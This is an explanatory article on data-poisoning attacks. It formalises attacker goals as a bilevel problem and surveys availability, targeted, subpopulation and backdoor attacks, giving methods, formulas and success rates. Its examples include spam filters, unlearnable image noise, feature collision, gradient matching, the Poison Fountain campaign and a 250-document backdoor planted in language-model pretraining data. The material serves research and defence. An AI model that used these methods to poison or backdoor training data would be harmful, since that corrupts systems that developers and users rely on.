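# What Data Poisoning Attackers Want: Goals from Lowering Accuracy to Steering Behaviour

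## What data poisoning is and how an attacker's goal is written down

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters examples in a machine-learning system's training data so that the finished model does what the attacker wants. The attacker rarely needs to break into a system, because developers gather data from the open web, users and contractors, and an outsider can plant material through any of these sources. For example, to train its language model GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages from links that at least three Reddit users had interacted with. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* that a few Reddit accounts were therefore enough to get a page into the training data.

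Attackers' goals vary widely. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists some cases from outside the laboratory. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements from users. Extremists tagged pictures of portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search. Researchers have built attacks that lower a model's accuracy on all inputs, cause an error on one chosen photograph, or make a chatbot promote a brand. Some people poison their own data so they can later prove that a company trained on it without permission.

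### Training, loss and the trained model

A training set is a collection of examples. In the simplest kind of learning, each example pairs an input, such as an e-mail, with a label, such as "spam". The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input into a predicted label. A loss function gives each prediction a score, called the loss, which is low when the prediction matches the label and higher the further the prediction is from it. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss on the training set as small as possible, usually by changing them a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the loss. The trained model is the formula with its final parameters.

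A low loss on the training set is only useful if future inputs resemble the training examples. Researchers often assume that they do, and *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses the statistical term for this assumption, stationarity. An attacker who poisons the training data deliberately violates it.

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text, so the text needs no separate labels. The training text runs to trillions of tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*), most of them from the web. For example, pages from the nonprofit archive Common Crawl make up 85.3% of Dolma, an open pretraining collection of three trillion tokens. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent. It typically starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is training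 on example answers, followed by training on human preferences between answers.

Different people could tamper with the data at each of these stages. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get poisoned text into the pretraining data. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and an attacker might become one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that researchers know less about how practical this second route is.

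### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Write D for the clean training set and D_p for the poison. The developer, who cannot tell them apart, minimises the loss on both together. The attacker chooses D_p in the knowledge that this will happen. With θ for the model's parameters and G for a score of how well the trained model serves the attacker, the problem is:

> choose D_p to maximise G(θ′),
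> where θ′ is the θ that minimises loss(D ∪ D_p, θ).

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation with another optimisation inside it. The attacker can affect the inner line only through D_p, which has its own limits, such as how many examples the attacker can place and how strange they may look. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, argue that all data poisoning fits this form and that most practical methods are shortcuts to a solution.

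Scoring a candidate D_p directly means training a model on it, which takes a lot of computation for a neural network. Some methods therefore simulate only a few steps of training and work backwards through them to see how each poisoned example should change. The attacker usually does not have D either. In the setting of Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker has a separate sample from the same source and enough computing power to train a comparable model on it. Some attacks need no search. To make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase, Souly and colleagues wrote documents in which gibberish follows the phrase.

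### Target damage and collateral damage

The score G could be anything, which makes it a poor tool for comparing attacks. Jagielski and colleagues give it structure by separating two distributions of inputs. The attacker wants to compromise the model on the target distribution, 𝒟_targ, and wants it to work as before on 𝒟_clean. Target damage is the change in the model's behaviour on 𝒟_targ, and collateral damage is unwanted change on 𝒟_clean. Most attackers try to keep collateral damage low so that a developer who tests the model on ordinary inputs will see nothing wrong.

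Let the script letter 𝒟 stand for the whole distribution of ordinary inputs, as opposed to the finite training set D. Three well-known kinds of attack then differ only in what goes into the two slots:

- In an availability attack, 𝒟_targ is 𝒟 itself and 𝒟_clean is empty. The attacker wants errors in general.
- In a targeted attack, 𝒟_targ is one input or a handful, known in advance, and 𝒟_clean is 𝒟 with those inputs taken out.
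- In a backdoor attack, 𝒟_clean is all of 𝒟, and 𝒟_targ is Pert(𝒟), the same inputs after the attacker has added a trigger, meaning a pattern that switches the bad behaviour on.

Jagielski and colleagues introduced the subpopulation attack, which falls between the first two because it targets a group of similar inputs, including ones the attacker has never seen.

Cinà and colleagues write each attacker's goal as a loss to maximise or minimise. In an availability attack, the attacker maximises the model's loss on clean test data. In a targeted attack, the attacker minimises the sum of two losses. The first is the loss on clean data with the correct labels, which limits collateral damage. The second is the loss on the target inputs with the labels the attacker wants the model to give them. A backdoor attack uses the same sum, with the trigger added to the target inputs.

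The pair of distributions doesn't specify which wrong answer the attacker wants or what the attacker must be able to do. Cinà and colleagues treat the first as a separate property, "error specificity", which covers whether an attacker wants a particular mistake, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit, or will accept any mistake. An example of the second is that a backdoor is useful only if somebody puts the trigger into an input once the model is running. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

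### One spam filter, four goals

SpamBayes is a spam filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores to label a message legitimate, spam or unsure. In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues trained it on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. Without an attack, it correctly labelled 97% of legitimate mail and 80% of spam. An attacker who can get about ten messages into that training set could pursue at least four goals.

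| Goal | Target distribution (𝒟_targ) | To be left intact (𝒟_clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: make the filter useless | all mail, 𝒟 | nothing |
| Targeted: block a competitor's bid | that one message | 𝒟 without that message |
| Subpopulation: block all mail from one hospital | the messages in 𝒟 from that hospital | the rest of 𝒟 |
| Backdoor: deliver any spam that contains a chosen phrase | spam from 𝒟 with the phrase added | all of 𝒟 |

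For the first goal, the attacker can solve the bilevel problem analytically. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, who published the attack in 2008, observed that the scores of different words do not affect each other and that adding a word to an attack message never lowers the expected spam score of the next legitimate message. The best attack message therefore contains every word. When the victim trains the filter on this message as spam, the filter starts to treat every word as a sign of spam.

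Barreno and colleagues found that when attack messages made up 1% of the training set, this ideal attack left only 4.6% of legitimate mail correctly labelled. An English dictionary, which an attacker might really use, left 66%. A list of words common in Usenet discussion groups left 47%, because people's mail contains slang and misspellings.

The same attack increased the share of spam the filter caught, from 80% to 98% with the English dictionary. On mail that is half spam, overall accuracy therefore fell only from about 88% to 82%, even though a third of legitimate messages were no longer labelled clean. Strictly speaking, the target distribution is legitimate mail, and a tester who looked only at overall accuracy would miss most of the damage.

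To block the competitor's bid, the attacker needs some idea of what it will say. The attacker fills spam messages with words the bid is likely to contain, such as the names of the rival company and its products. With the same 1% of the training set, an attacker who guessed every word right got the target message labelled spam 86% of the time and unsure the other 14%. The message reached the inbox as legitimate only 5.8% of the time when the attacker guessed half the words, and 78% of the time when the attacker guessed a tenth.

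These figures measure target damage. A defence from the same study indirectly shows the collateral damage. It trains the filter with and without each new message and rejects the message if including it lowers accuracy on other mail. The defence caught every dictionary message but only 7% to 25% of the messages aimed at a single e-mail, since those barely affect how the filter handles other mail.

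Barreno and colleagues ran only the first two attacks; the hospital and secret phrase examples are illustrations. The backdoor would also need a stronger attacker than Nelson and colleagues assumed. It works best when the victim files the poisoned messages as legitimate, but they assumed that attack mail always enters training as spam.

### Poison budget and clean-label poison

The ten messages are the attacker's poison budget, the amount of training data the attacker controls. Researchers state it as a count, a share of the training data, or both. For example, *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on instruction-tuned language models, uses "20 poisoned examples (2% of the training set)".

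The attacker's share of the training data depends on whether one counts messages or tokens. In one of the 2008 experiments, 204 attack messages made up 2% of the training set, but each contained such a long word list that together they held about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, or some 86% of the total. The share also depends on whether the poison is measured against the clean data or against all the data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds poison in proportion to the clean tokens, then converts the ratio r of poison to clean data into a share of the total, r/(1 + r). The two figures are nearly equal when r is 1%, but when r is 50%, poison makes up a third of the total.

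For large models, an attack's success can depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues put 250 poisoned documents into the pretraining data of models of several sizes. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, but the attack worked about equally well on both. If the attack had needed a fixed share of the data, the larger model would have required more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smaller one.

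Early theory described attackers by the share of the examples they controlled. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Kearns and Li for an attacker with arbitrary control over a share β of the examples. If the developer wants an error rate of at most ε, the attacker can in general prevent it once β reaches ε/(1 + ε), which is just under 4.8% of the data for a 5% error target. This is a worst-case bound, and it does not cover how hard it is to find the poison.

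Besides the budget, which limits the amount of poison, there may be a limit on how the poison can look. Clean-label poison is a poisoned example whose label, or response in the case of a language model, looks correct to a human reader. A careful annotator would fix a photograph of a dog labelled "cat", but would see nothing to fix in a clean-label example. One method makes small changes to the pixels of a correctly labelled picture so that the network's internal representation of it resembles that of the picture the attacker wants misclassified. NIST defines the term by the attacker's capability, as poisoning by an attacker who does not control the labels.

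The dictionary attack meets that definition because its messages really are spam and the victim labels them as spam. A correct label makes poison harder to spot, but the content can still reveal it. A person who opened one of these messages would notice something wrong, because it contains 98,568 words.

### Integrity, availability and privacy

Much of the vocabulary for attackers' goals is older than these formulas. It comes from computer security and entered the field through work on detectors such as spam filters and intrusion detection systems, where a "positive" is an alarm. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks on such systems along three axes. The first separates attacks that influence training, which include poisoning, from attacks that only probe the finished system. The second runs from targeted attacks on one or a few inputs to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of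 inputs.

The third axis is the kind of security violation. An integrity violation lets hostile input through as harmless, which is a false negative. An availability violation causes so many false negatives and false positives (harmless input that the system blocks) that the system becomes unusable. By 2010 Barreno and colleagues had tied availability violations more closely to false positives.

Either violation can be targeted or indiscriminate. In a targeted integrity attack by poisoning, for example, a spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" might first mail the victim an innocent note that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages use the same words, so a filter that looks only at individual words cannot tell them apart. Once the filter has trained on the note as legitimate mail, it is more likely to let the advertisement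 in.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added privacy as a third violation, in which the attacker obtains confidential information from the learner. They said that the 2006 scheme had not covered it. Poisoning attacks on privacy now exist, but Cinà and colleagues knew of none in 2022. They kept all three violations and left privacy out of their overview diagram.

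By 2022, the meanings of "integrity" and "availability" had changed. Cinà and colleagues still define an integrity violation as malicious activity that evades detection, but they classify all targeted and backdoor attacks as integrity attacks and all indiscriminate ones as availability attacks. The blocked bid is a targeted availability attack in the 2010 scheme, because the filter stops a legitimate message, but an integrity attack in the 2022 scheme, because only one message is affected and the filter otherwise works.

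NIST has since dropped the link between integrity violations and false negatives. It defines an integrity violation as an attack that forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce the predictions the attacker wants, and an availability breakdown as one that disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. Some attacks still have two names under these definitions. Souly and colleagues call their gibberish attack "denial of service", the classic availability term, but in terms of target and clean distributions it is a backdoor, because the model behaves normally for everyone who does not type the trigger.

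## Availability attacks: lowering accuracy on everything

An availability attacker wants a model to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs and doesn't need to preserve any of its behaviour. The score G in the bilevel problem is the model's loss on 𝒟, the whole distribution of ordinary inputs. Nobody can compute a loss over all possible inputs, so the attacker estimates it on a sample of clean examples, called a validation set. Any kind of mistake will do, and *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) calls such an attack "error-generic". The definition also sets no minimum for the intended damage. Some published attacks lower a model's accuracy by one percentage point, and others leave it little better than guessing.

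### One mislabelled digit

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how to search for the most harmful example an attacker could add to the training data. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary, with as wide a gap as possible between them. Only the training examples at the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side affect where the boundary lies, so one badly placed example can shift it.

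The task was to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1, in images from the MNIST collection. The SVM had 100 training images. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows all of them, knows the learning algorithm and can choose the label of the poison. They called the first assumption generally unrealistic and used it to find the worst case. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Copy an image of a 7 and label it "1".
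2. Train the SVM with this image included and measure its loss on 500 validation images. The loss is L = Σ max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is an image's correct label, written as +1 or −1, and f(x) is the SVM's score for it. An image adds nothing to L if it lies on the correct side of the boundary and outside the gap. Otherwise it adds more the further it lies in the wrong direction.
3. Work out how L would change if each of the poisoned image's 784 pixels became slightly lighter or darker. Together, these rates of change are the gradient.
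4. Change the pixels by a small step in the direction that raises L fastest, retrain the SVM and go back to step 3. Stop when L barely rises any more.

The third step is the difficult one, because a pixel of the poison affects L only through the retrained SVM. Retraining once for every pixel would be slow, so Biggio and colleagues used conditions that every fully trained SVM satisfies. For instance, if the poison moves by a tiny amount, training examples exactly at the edge of the gap must stay there. These conditions give a set of linear equations whose solution shows how the boundary will shift. The solution is valid only while no example moves onto or off the edge, so the attacker has to take small steps.

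In the runs the researchers showed, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than the mislabelled image did before the search began. The final images look like blends of the two digits, with the foot of the 7 straightened until it resembles a 1.

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) later reported that each of those runs was the best of five attempts from different starting images, so they make the attack look stronger than it is. When the researchers added several poisoned images and averaged over many runs without picking the best, the attacker had to poison at least 4% to 6% of the training data to reach the same error rates.

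### Why neural networks are harder to damage

A training set of 100 images is also tiny. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) kept the poison at 3% of the training set while varying the set's size. Both the SVM attack and the "back-gradient" attack from the 2017 paper became weaker as the set grew. The back-gradient attack had almost doubled a simple classifier's error rate with less than 6% poison.

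Neural networks add other difficulties. The attacker still has to know how the trained parameters respond to a change in the poison, but neural networks have no simple set of conditions for calculating this quickly. The exact calculation involves inverting a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter, and a common approximation is inaccurate for neural networks. Many older methods also build poisoned examples one at a time. The back-gradient attack ran for 2,153 hours on the full MNIST training set and lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, by 0.09 percentage points.

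Networks also tolerate a lot of bad data. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, two networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points of accuracy. This is probably because a large network is flexible enough to memorise the odd mislabelled example as an exception, while a linear SVM can fit a mislabelled 7 only by moving the boundary for other 7s too.

Their own attack treats poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the developer responds by training a model. The attacker trains a separate network that turns clean images into poisoned ones, thousands at a time, without changing their labels. Each update accounts for how the developer's model will change in response. To measure the damage, the researchers trained a new model from scratch on the clean images plus a number of poisoned images equal to 3% of the clean training set. CIFAR-10, the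 second dataset, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes. ResNet-18 is a standard image network.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without poison | Fall with flipped labels (points) | Fall with optimised poison (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| MNIST | Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 |
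| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 |

The accuracy losses were small in absolute terms, but the attack more than doubled ResNet-18's error rate, from about 5% to 10.6%. It took 162 hours on eight GPUs. Adding more poison increased the damage only modestly, and at large budgets the accuracy loss was much smaller than the share of poisoned data. Lu and colleagues had hoped for an accuracy drop far larger than the poison budget.

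### Validation exposes the damage

An availability attacker chooses poisoned training data that raises the model's loss on clean examples outside the training set. Developers measure that same loss when they validate a model, so a more effective attack produces worse results on the developer's own test. Unlike a targeted or backdoor attacker, an availability attacker can't avoid this by keeping collateral damage low, because lowering accuracy across all inputs is the goal.

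Poisoned examples can be much harder to detect than the drop in accuracy they cause. The images that Lu and colleagues made to poison neural networks look very similar to clean ones and have correct labels. The most effective filter they tried, which removes the training examples with the most unusual gradients, only reduced the MNIST convolutional network's accuracy loss from 1.11 to 0.98 percentage points.

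Validation can still miss an attack. A ResNet-18 with 89.4% accuracy would alarm a developer whose previous version reached 95%, but a developer working with a new dataset may have nothing to compare it with. Overall accuracy can also understate the harm, as it did for the spam filter that stopped recognising a third of legitimate mail. The validation examples also have to be clean, and if the developer sets aside part of the same scraped data for testing, those examples may be poisoned too.

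### Unlearnable examples

The owners of a dataset can poison all of it before publishing it. Someone might want to post photographs that friends can enjoy but are useless for training a face recognition system. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed adding a faint pattern to every image for this purpose. No colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. The labels stay correct, so these images are clean-label poison.

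The pattern is "error-minimising noise". Training changes a model's parameters to reduce the loss, so a model learns almost nothing from an image that already has almost no loss. To make the noise, the researchers alternated between training a network for a few steps and slightly altering the images to lower its loss, until the error was close to zero. They made one version with different noise for each image and another with the same noise for every image in a class.

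A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images correctly classified about 95% of clean test images. Adding noise to every training image reduced accuracy to 19.93% when the noise was made separately for each image and 16.42% when it was made for each class. Random guessing would give 10%. On 100 classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, class-by-class noise reduced accuracy from 76.52% to 2.70%. The noise also lowered the accuracy of types of network other than the one the researchers used to make it.

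Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, offered a different explanation of why this works. They trained a linear model, one of the simplest classifiers, to predict the label from the noise alone for several such attacks. It was right on 100% of the training examples for error-minimising noise and on at least 91.5% for every other attack tested, compared with 49.9% on the clean images. The noise therefore gives the network an easy way to predict the label without learning what a bird or a ship looks like, but this shortcut is missing from clean images.

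To test the shortcut explanation, Yu and colleagues generated artificial patterns that a linear model could easily separate, without using any neural network. These worked as well as carefully optimised noise and took seconds to make for ImageNet, compared with dozens of hours for earlier methods. The shortcut explanation also accounts for why noise that *raises* a network's loss can ruin a training set, which is hard to explain if the noise works by leaving "nothing to learn". Yu and colleagues cite other experiments showing this effect, although Huang and colleagues had found their own image-by-image version of such noise ineffective.

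### Partly perturbed data, and whether the goal is the same

Few data owners control a whole training set. Huang and colleagues therefore added noise to only some of the CIFAR-10 images, chosen at random. For comparison, they also trained a model on the remaining clean images alone. These are the results for image-by-image noise:

| Share of images with noise | Accuracy when trained on all images | Accuracy when trained on the clean images only |
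|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | (none left) |

With noise on 80% of the images, the model still reached almost 87% accuracy, about 2.5 points higher than if those 40,000 images had been deleted. The noise therefore failed as sabotage, but it came close to succeeding as data protection because the developer gained so little from the images.

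Researchers often treat the two goals as one. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses "availability attacks" as another name for unlearnable examples and counts the 2012 SVM attack among the earliest of them. There is some mathematical basis for this, since Lu and colleagues give both problems the same outer objective, in which the attacker maximises the loss on clean validation data. Only the inner training problem differs. The developer trains on D ∪ D_p in an ordinary attack, but on D_p alone when the owner has perturbed everything.

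When Lu and colleagues used error-minimising noise in an ordinary attack with a 3% budget, ResNet-18 lost 0.19 points of accuracy, compared with 5.54 under their own method. The noise makes the perturbed images useless for training but does almost nothing to stop a network learning from clean ones.

The data owner's goal also differs from an availability attacker's when the training set includes other people's data. Let C be everyone else's clean data and U the owner's perturbed data. The attacker wants a model trained on C ∪ U to perform badly, while the owner only needs it to perform no better than a model trained on C alone. These goals are the same when C is empty and differ more as C grows, so unlearnable examples are an availability attack in the strict sense only when they make up essentially the whole training set.

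An owner may also want the model to fail on one group of inputs. When Huang and colleagues added noise only to the training images of birds, and to all of them, the model misclassified most birds but handled the other nine classes normally. They then used the method to protect the faces of 50 people in a dataset with 10,525 others. A recognition model identified the protected people in 16% of their clean test photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. The goal in both cases is closer to that of a subpopulation attack because the target distribution is a group.

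The protection did not extend to face verification, where a system compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. Verification still worked well on the 50 protected people, because the model had learned from the other faces which features to compare. It broke down only when every face in the training set had added noise.

### How developers can undo the protection

A developer who wants to use the images can try to remove or weaken the shortcut. One option is data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, for example by cropping or flipping them. Another is adversarial training, which repeatedly alters the images in whatever way most increases the model's loss, so that the model cannot rely on faint patterns.

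Huang and colleagues tried both on CIFAR-10. The best of four augmentation methods brought accuracy back to 58.51%. Adversarial training brought it to 79%, even with slightly stronger noise. Since then, each side has kept answering the other:

- *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) confirmed that adversarial training breaks the protection and introduced noise that minimises the loss of an adversarially trained model instead.
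- *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) combined several augmentations to make the images learnable again. The combination worked even when the data owner knew about it and designed the noise accordingly.
- *ARMOR* (2025) answered with noise designed to survive augmentation. In a test with two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes protected, a model trained with augmentation scored 50.80% on those classes with image-by-image error-minimising noise and 28.65% with the new noise.
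- *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy after adversarial training on its images, 21.5% below training on the originals. Some of that gap probably comes from adversarial training itself, which usually costs accuracy on clean data too.

New countermeasures, such as *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026), were still appearing in October 2026. The developer has the advantage of moving second, because the owner must choose the noise before publishing an image and cannot change copies that others have already downloaded, while the developer can wait for a better countermeasure.

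Many developers do not need a countermeasure, because they start from a pretrained model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 84.10% with clean images, 61.82% with error-minimising noise and 82.72% with one newer kind of noise. The pretrained model already has useful features for recognising objects, so it relies less on the shortcut in the noise. When the researchers replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, the protection gradually returned.

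Li and colleagues also found a way to restore it. They simulated a pretrained model learning the correct labels, then adjusted the noise to push each image towards a wrong class. This reduced accuracy to 14.40% on the same test. The data owner still has to perturb the whole training set, as in the earlier experiments.

### Poison Fountain

In January 2026 a group of activists started Poison Fountain, an open campaign to damage AI models through their training data. On their website, quoted in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), they describe machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and write that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told the technology news site The Register that the members work for major US AI companies.

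The group asks website owners to hide links in their pages. People are unlikely to follow these links, but the automated crawlers that collect training data may. The links lead to what the group calls a "practically endless stream" of poisoned data, which the source described as computer code with logic errors and other bugs.

The organisers' stated aim matches that of an availability attack, since they want to harm models in general and are not trying to preserve any behaviour. But the data they serve is narrower than that aim. A model that learned from buggy code would probably get worse at programming first, and it is unclear how far the damage would spread to other tasks, such as answering questions about history.

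An October 2025 paper by the AI company Anthropic inspired the group, according to a report in The Register quoted in *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, from the news aggregator Briefly. The paper appears to be the study by Souly and colleagues. That study used 250 documents to plant a backdoor, so it does not show that so few documents can make a model worse at everything.

A general attack probably needs more poisoned data than one tied to a rare trigger phrase. Few clean examples contain the trigger, so little competes with the poison, whereas a model trained on some buggy code is also trained on an enormous amount of working code. Developers can also filter their data. Landymore notes that it is unclear how many websites will join in and how easily AI companies will be able to sift out the poison.

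As of late 2026, no one seems to have reported a measured effect of Poison Fountain on a trained model. An outsider would struggle to measure it, because they would have to train the same large model with and without the poisoned pages.

AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community with 46,000 followers and reports that misinformation groups once got the AI search summary of DuckDuckGo, a search engine, to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The groups produced one chosen falsehood rather than a general loss of accuracy, and they may not have affected training at all, since a search summary can repeat a false claim from a web page the search engine has just retrieved.

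## Making a model fail on chosen inputs: targeted and subpopulation attacks

A targeted attacker chooses in advance one or a few inputs for the model to get wrong. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker wants the system to classify one particular bag as safe. The developer tests the system on other luggage, finds nothing wrong and deploys it.

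Let t be the target input and y_adv the label the attacker wants it to get. With θ′ again standing for the parameters after training on the poisoned data, the attacker's problem is:

> choose D_p to minimise loss(t, y_adv; θ′).

Researchers usually count an attack as a success only if the model gives the target the exact label the attacker chose. The attacker cannot alter the target, which rules out an evasion attack, where an input is changed to fool a finished model. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of face recognition at a staffed security desk, where nobody could wear a disguise.

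An attacker who controls the labels can simply add the target to the training set with the wrong label and let the network memorise it. Shafahi et al. and Geiping et al. therefore assume that somebody checks the labels, so the attack has to be "clean-label", meaning that every poisoned example carries a label that looks correct.

### Feature collision

An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer draws boundaries between the classes in the space of those features. Shafahi and colleagues used this to build a poisoned image that looks like one class to people and like another to the network. The attacker picks a target t, such as a photograph of a fish, and a base image b from the class the target should end up in, such as a dog. With f(x) for the features of image x, the poisoned image is:

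> p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term moves the features of p towards those of the fish. The second keeps p's pixels close to those of the dog, and β balances them. An annotator sees a dog and labels it "dog". Training then shifts the last layer's boundary to put p among the dogs, and the fish usually ends up on that side too because its features are almost the same.

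The researchers first tried this on transfer learning, in which a developer trains only the last layer of a pretrained network on a new task. The task was to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training photographs of each. They attacked 1,099 test images one at a time, using a single poisoned image for each, and succeeded every time. Accuracy on the test set fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

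Shafahi and colleagues warn that a perfect score is not generally possible. In their experiment, the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison.

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had attacked the same task in 2017 with a success rate of 57%. They used influence functions, which estimate how a small change to one training example would alter the trained model's loss on another input, without retraining. For a poisoned image x with label y, the estimated effect of its pixels on the target's loss is:

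> −∇θ loss(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇x∇θ loss(x, y)

The factor on the right measures how each pixel affects the poison's gradient. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts a change in that gradient into a shift of the trained parameters. The factor on the left converts that shift into a change in the target's loss. The attacker then changes the pixels in the direction that raises this loss. Because H is very large for a full neural network, the method works best when only a few parameters are trainable.

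Feature collision works less well when all of a network's layers are trained, for a different reason. In tests by Shafahi and colleagues, a single poisoned image failed because the early layers changed to separate the poison from the target. The researchers then used 50 poisoned images made from different base images, with a faint copy of the target blended into each. On CIFAR-10, this made a small pretrained network label a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. In a second test, which aimed to have airplanes labelled as frogs, the attack worked on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of those the network had classified with the least confidence.

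### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues wanted an attack that works on networks trained from scratch. If the target were in the training set with the attacker's chosen label, y_adv, every training step that used it would push the parameters towards the attacker's goal. The attacker can't add the mislabelled target, but can make correctly labelled images that push the parameters in the same direction.

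Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on the target with the label y_adv, and g_p the sum of the gradients for the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker adds faint noise to some images of class y_adv and adjusts it to minimise:

> B = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

B is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The attacker calculates both gradients on one network already trained on clean data, although the victim's parameters will take many other values during training. In practice, the match carried over to those values well enough that ordinary training steps in a poisoned network kept pushing the target towards the wrong label, whereas in a clean network they pushed it away from that label.

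An early version of the attack succeeded every time when the victim trained without data augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim cropped or flipped the training images. Simulating these changes while making the noise raised the success rate to 91%.

In one comparison of several methods, the attacker could alter 1% of the training images (500), changing each colour value by at most 16 out of 255. The victim was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials and feature collision in 1.25%. MetaPoison, an earlier attack that simulates a few steps of the victim's training, succeeded in 42.5%.

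On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned, although the researchers usually tried only ten targets per setting. Making the poison took less than four GPU hours, compared with an estimated 500 GPU days for MetaPoison. In the CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy on other images fell by only about 0.1 points.

The attack is weaker when the attacker does not know the type of network. In a CIFAR-10 test with fainter noise, poison made for a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on that network and 8% of the time on an older design called VGG11. The attack gave the target the attacker's label in one run out of five on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models on a customer's data without revealing how.

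Success rates also vary widely between targets, which an average can obscure. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching to try to get 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with eight trials for each of the 900 combinations of image and class. The average success rate was 79%. The attack worked in all eight trials for 59% of the combinations, but less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

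Xu and colleagues could partly predict which targets would be hard. They trained clean networks many times and recorded how often each test image got the right label across all passes through the training data. Images that the networks got right early and consistently were harder to poison. For some choices of wrong label, the attack succeeded on only 47% of these images, compared with 94% of the images that the networks often got wrong. This agrees with the airplane result from Shafahi and colleagues. An attacker who needs one particular bag to get through cannot choose an easier one, so the average success rate may be a poor guide to their chances.

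### Why the effect stays with known inputs

With both methods, the attacker needs the target to make the poison, because f(t) or g_t appears in the formula. Neither formula contains anything that would spread the mistake to other inputs, and a targeted attacker does not want it to spread. Jagielski and colleagues describe it as a limit of targeted attacks that they harm only the points they were made for. Accuracy on unrelated inputs hardly changes, which supports this, but there is less evidence about close variants of the target, such as a second scan of the same bag.

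Attacks with more targets succeed less often on each one. Geiping and colleagues kept the budget at 1% of CIFAR-10 and saw the success rate per target fall from 90% with one target to 65% with two and 36% with four. Raising the budget in step with the number of targets did not prevent the drop, and the rate was 31% with six targets and a 6% budget. The researchers picked the targets at random from one class, so they had little else in common and the poison had to match a different gradient for each.

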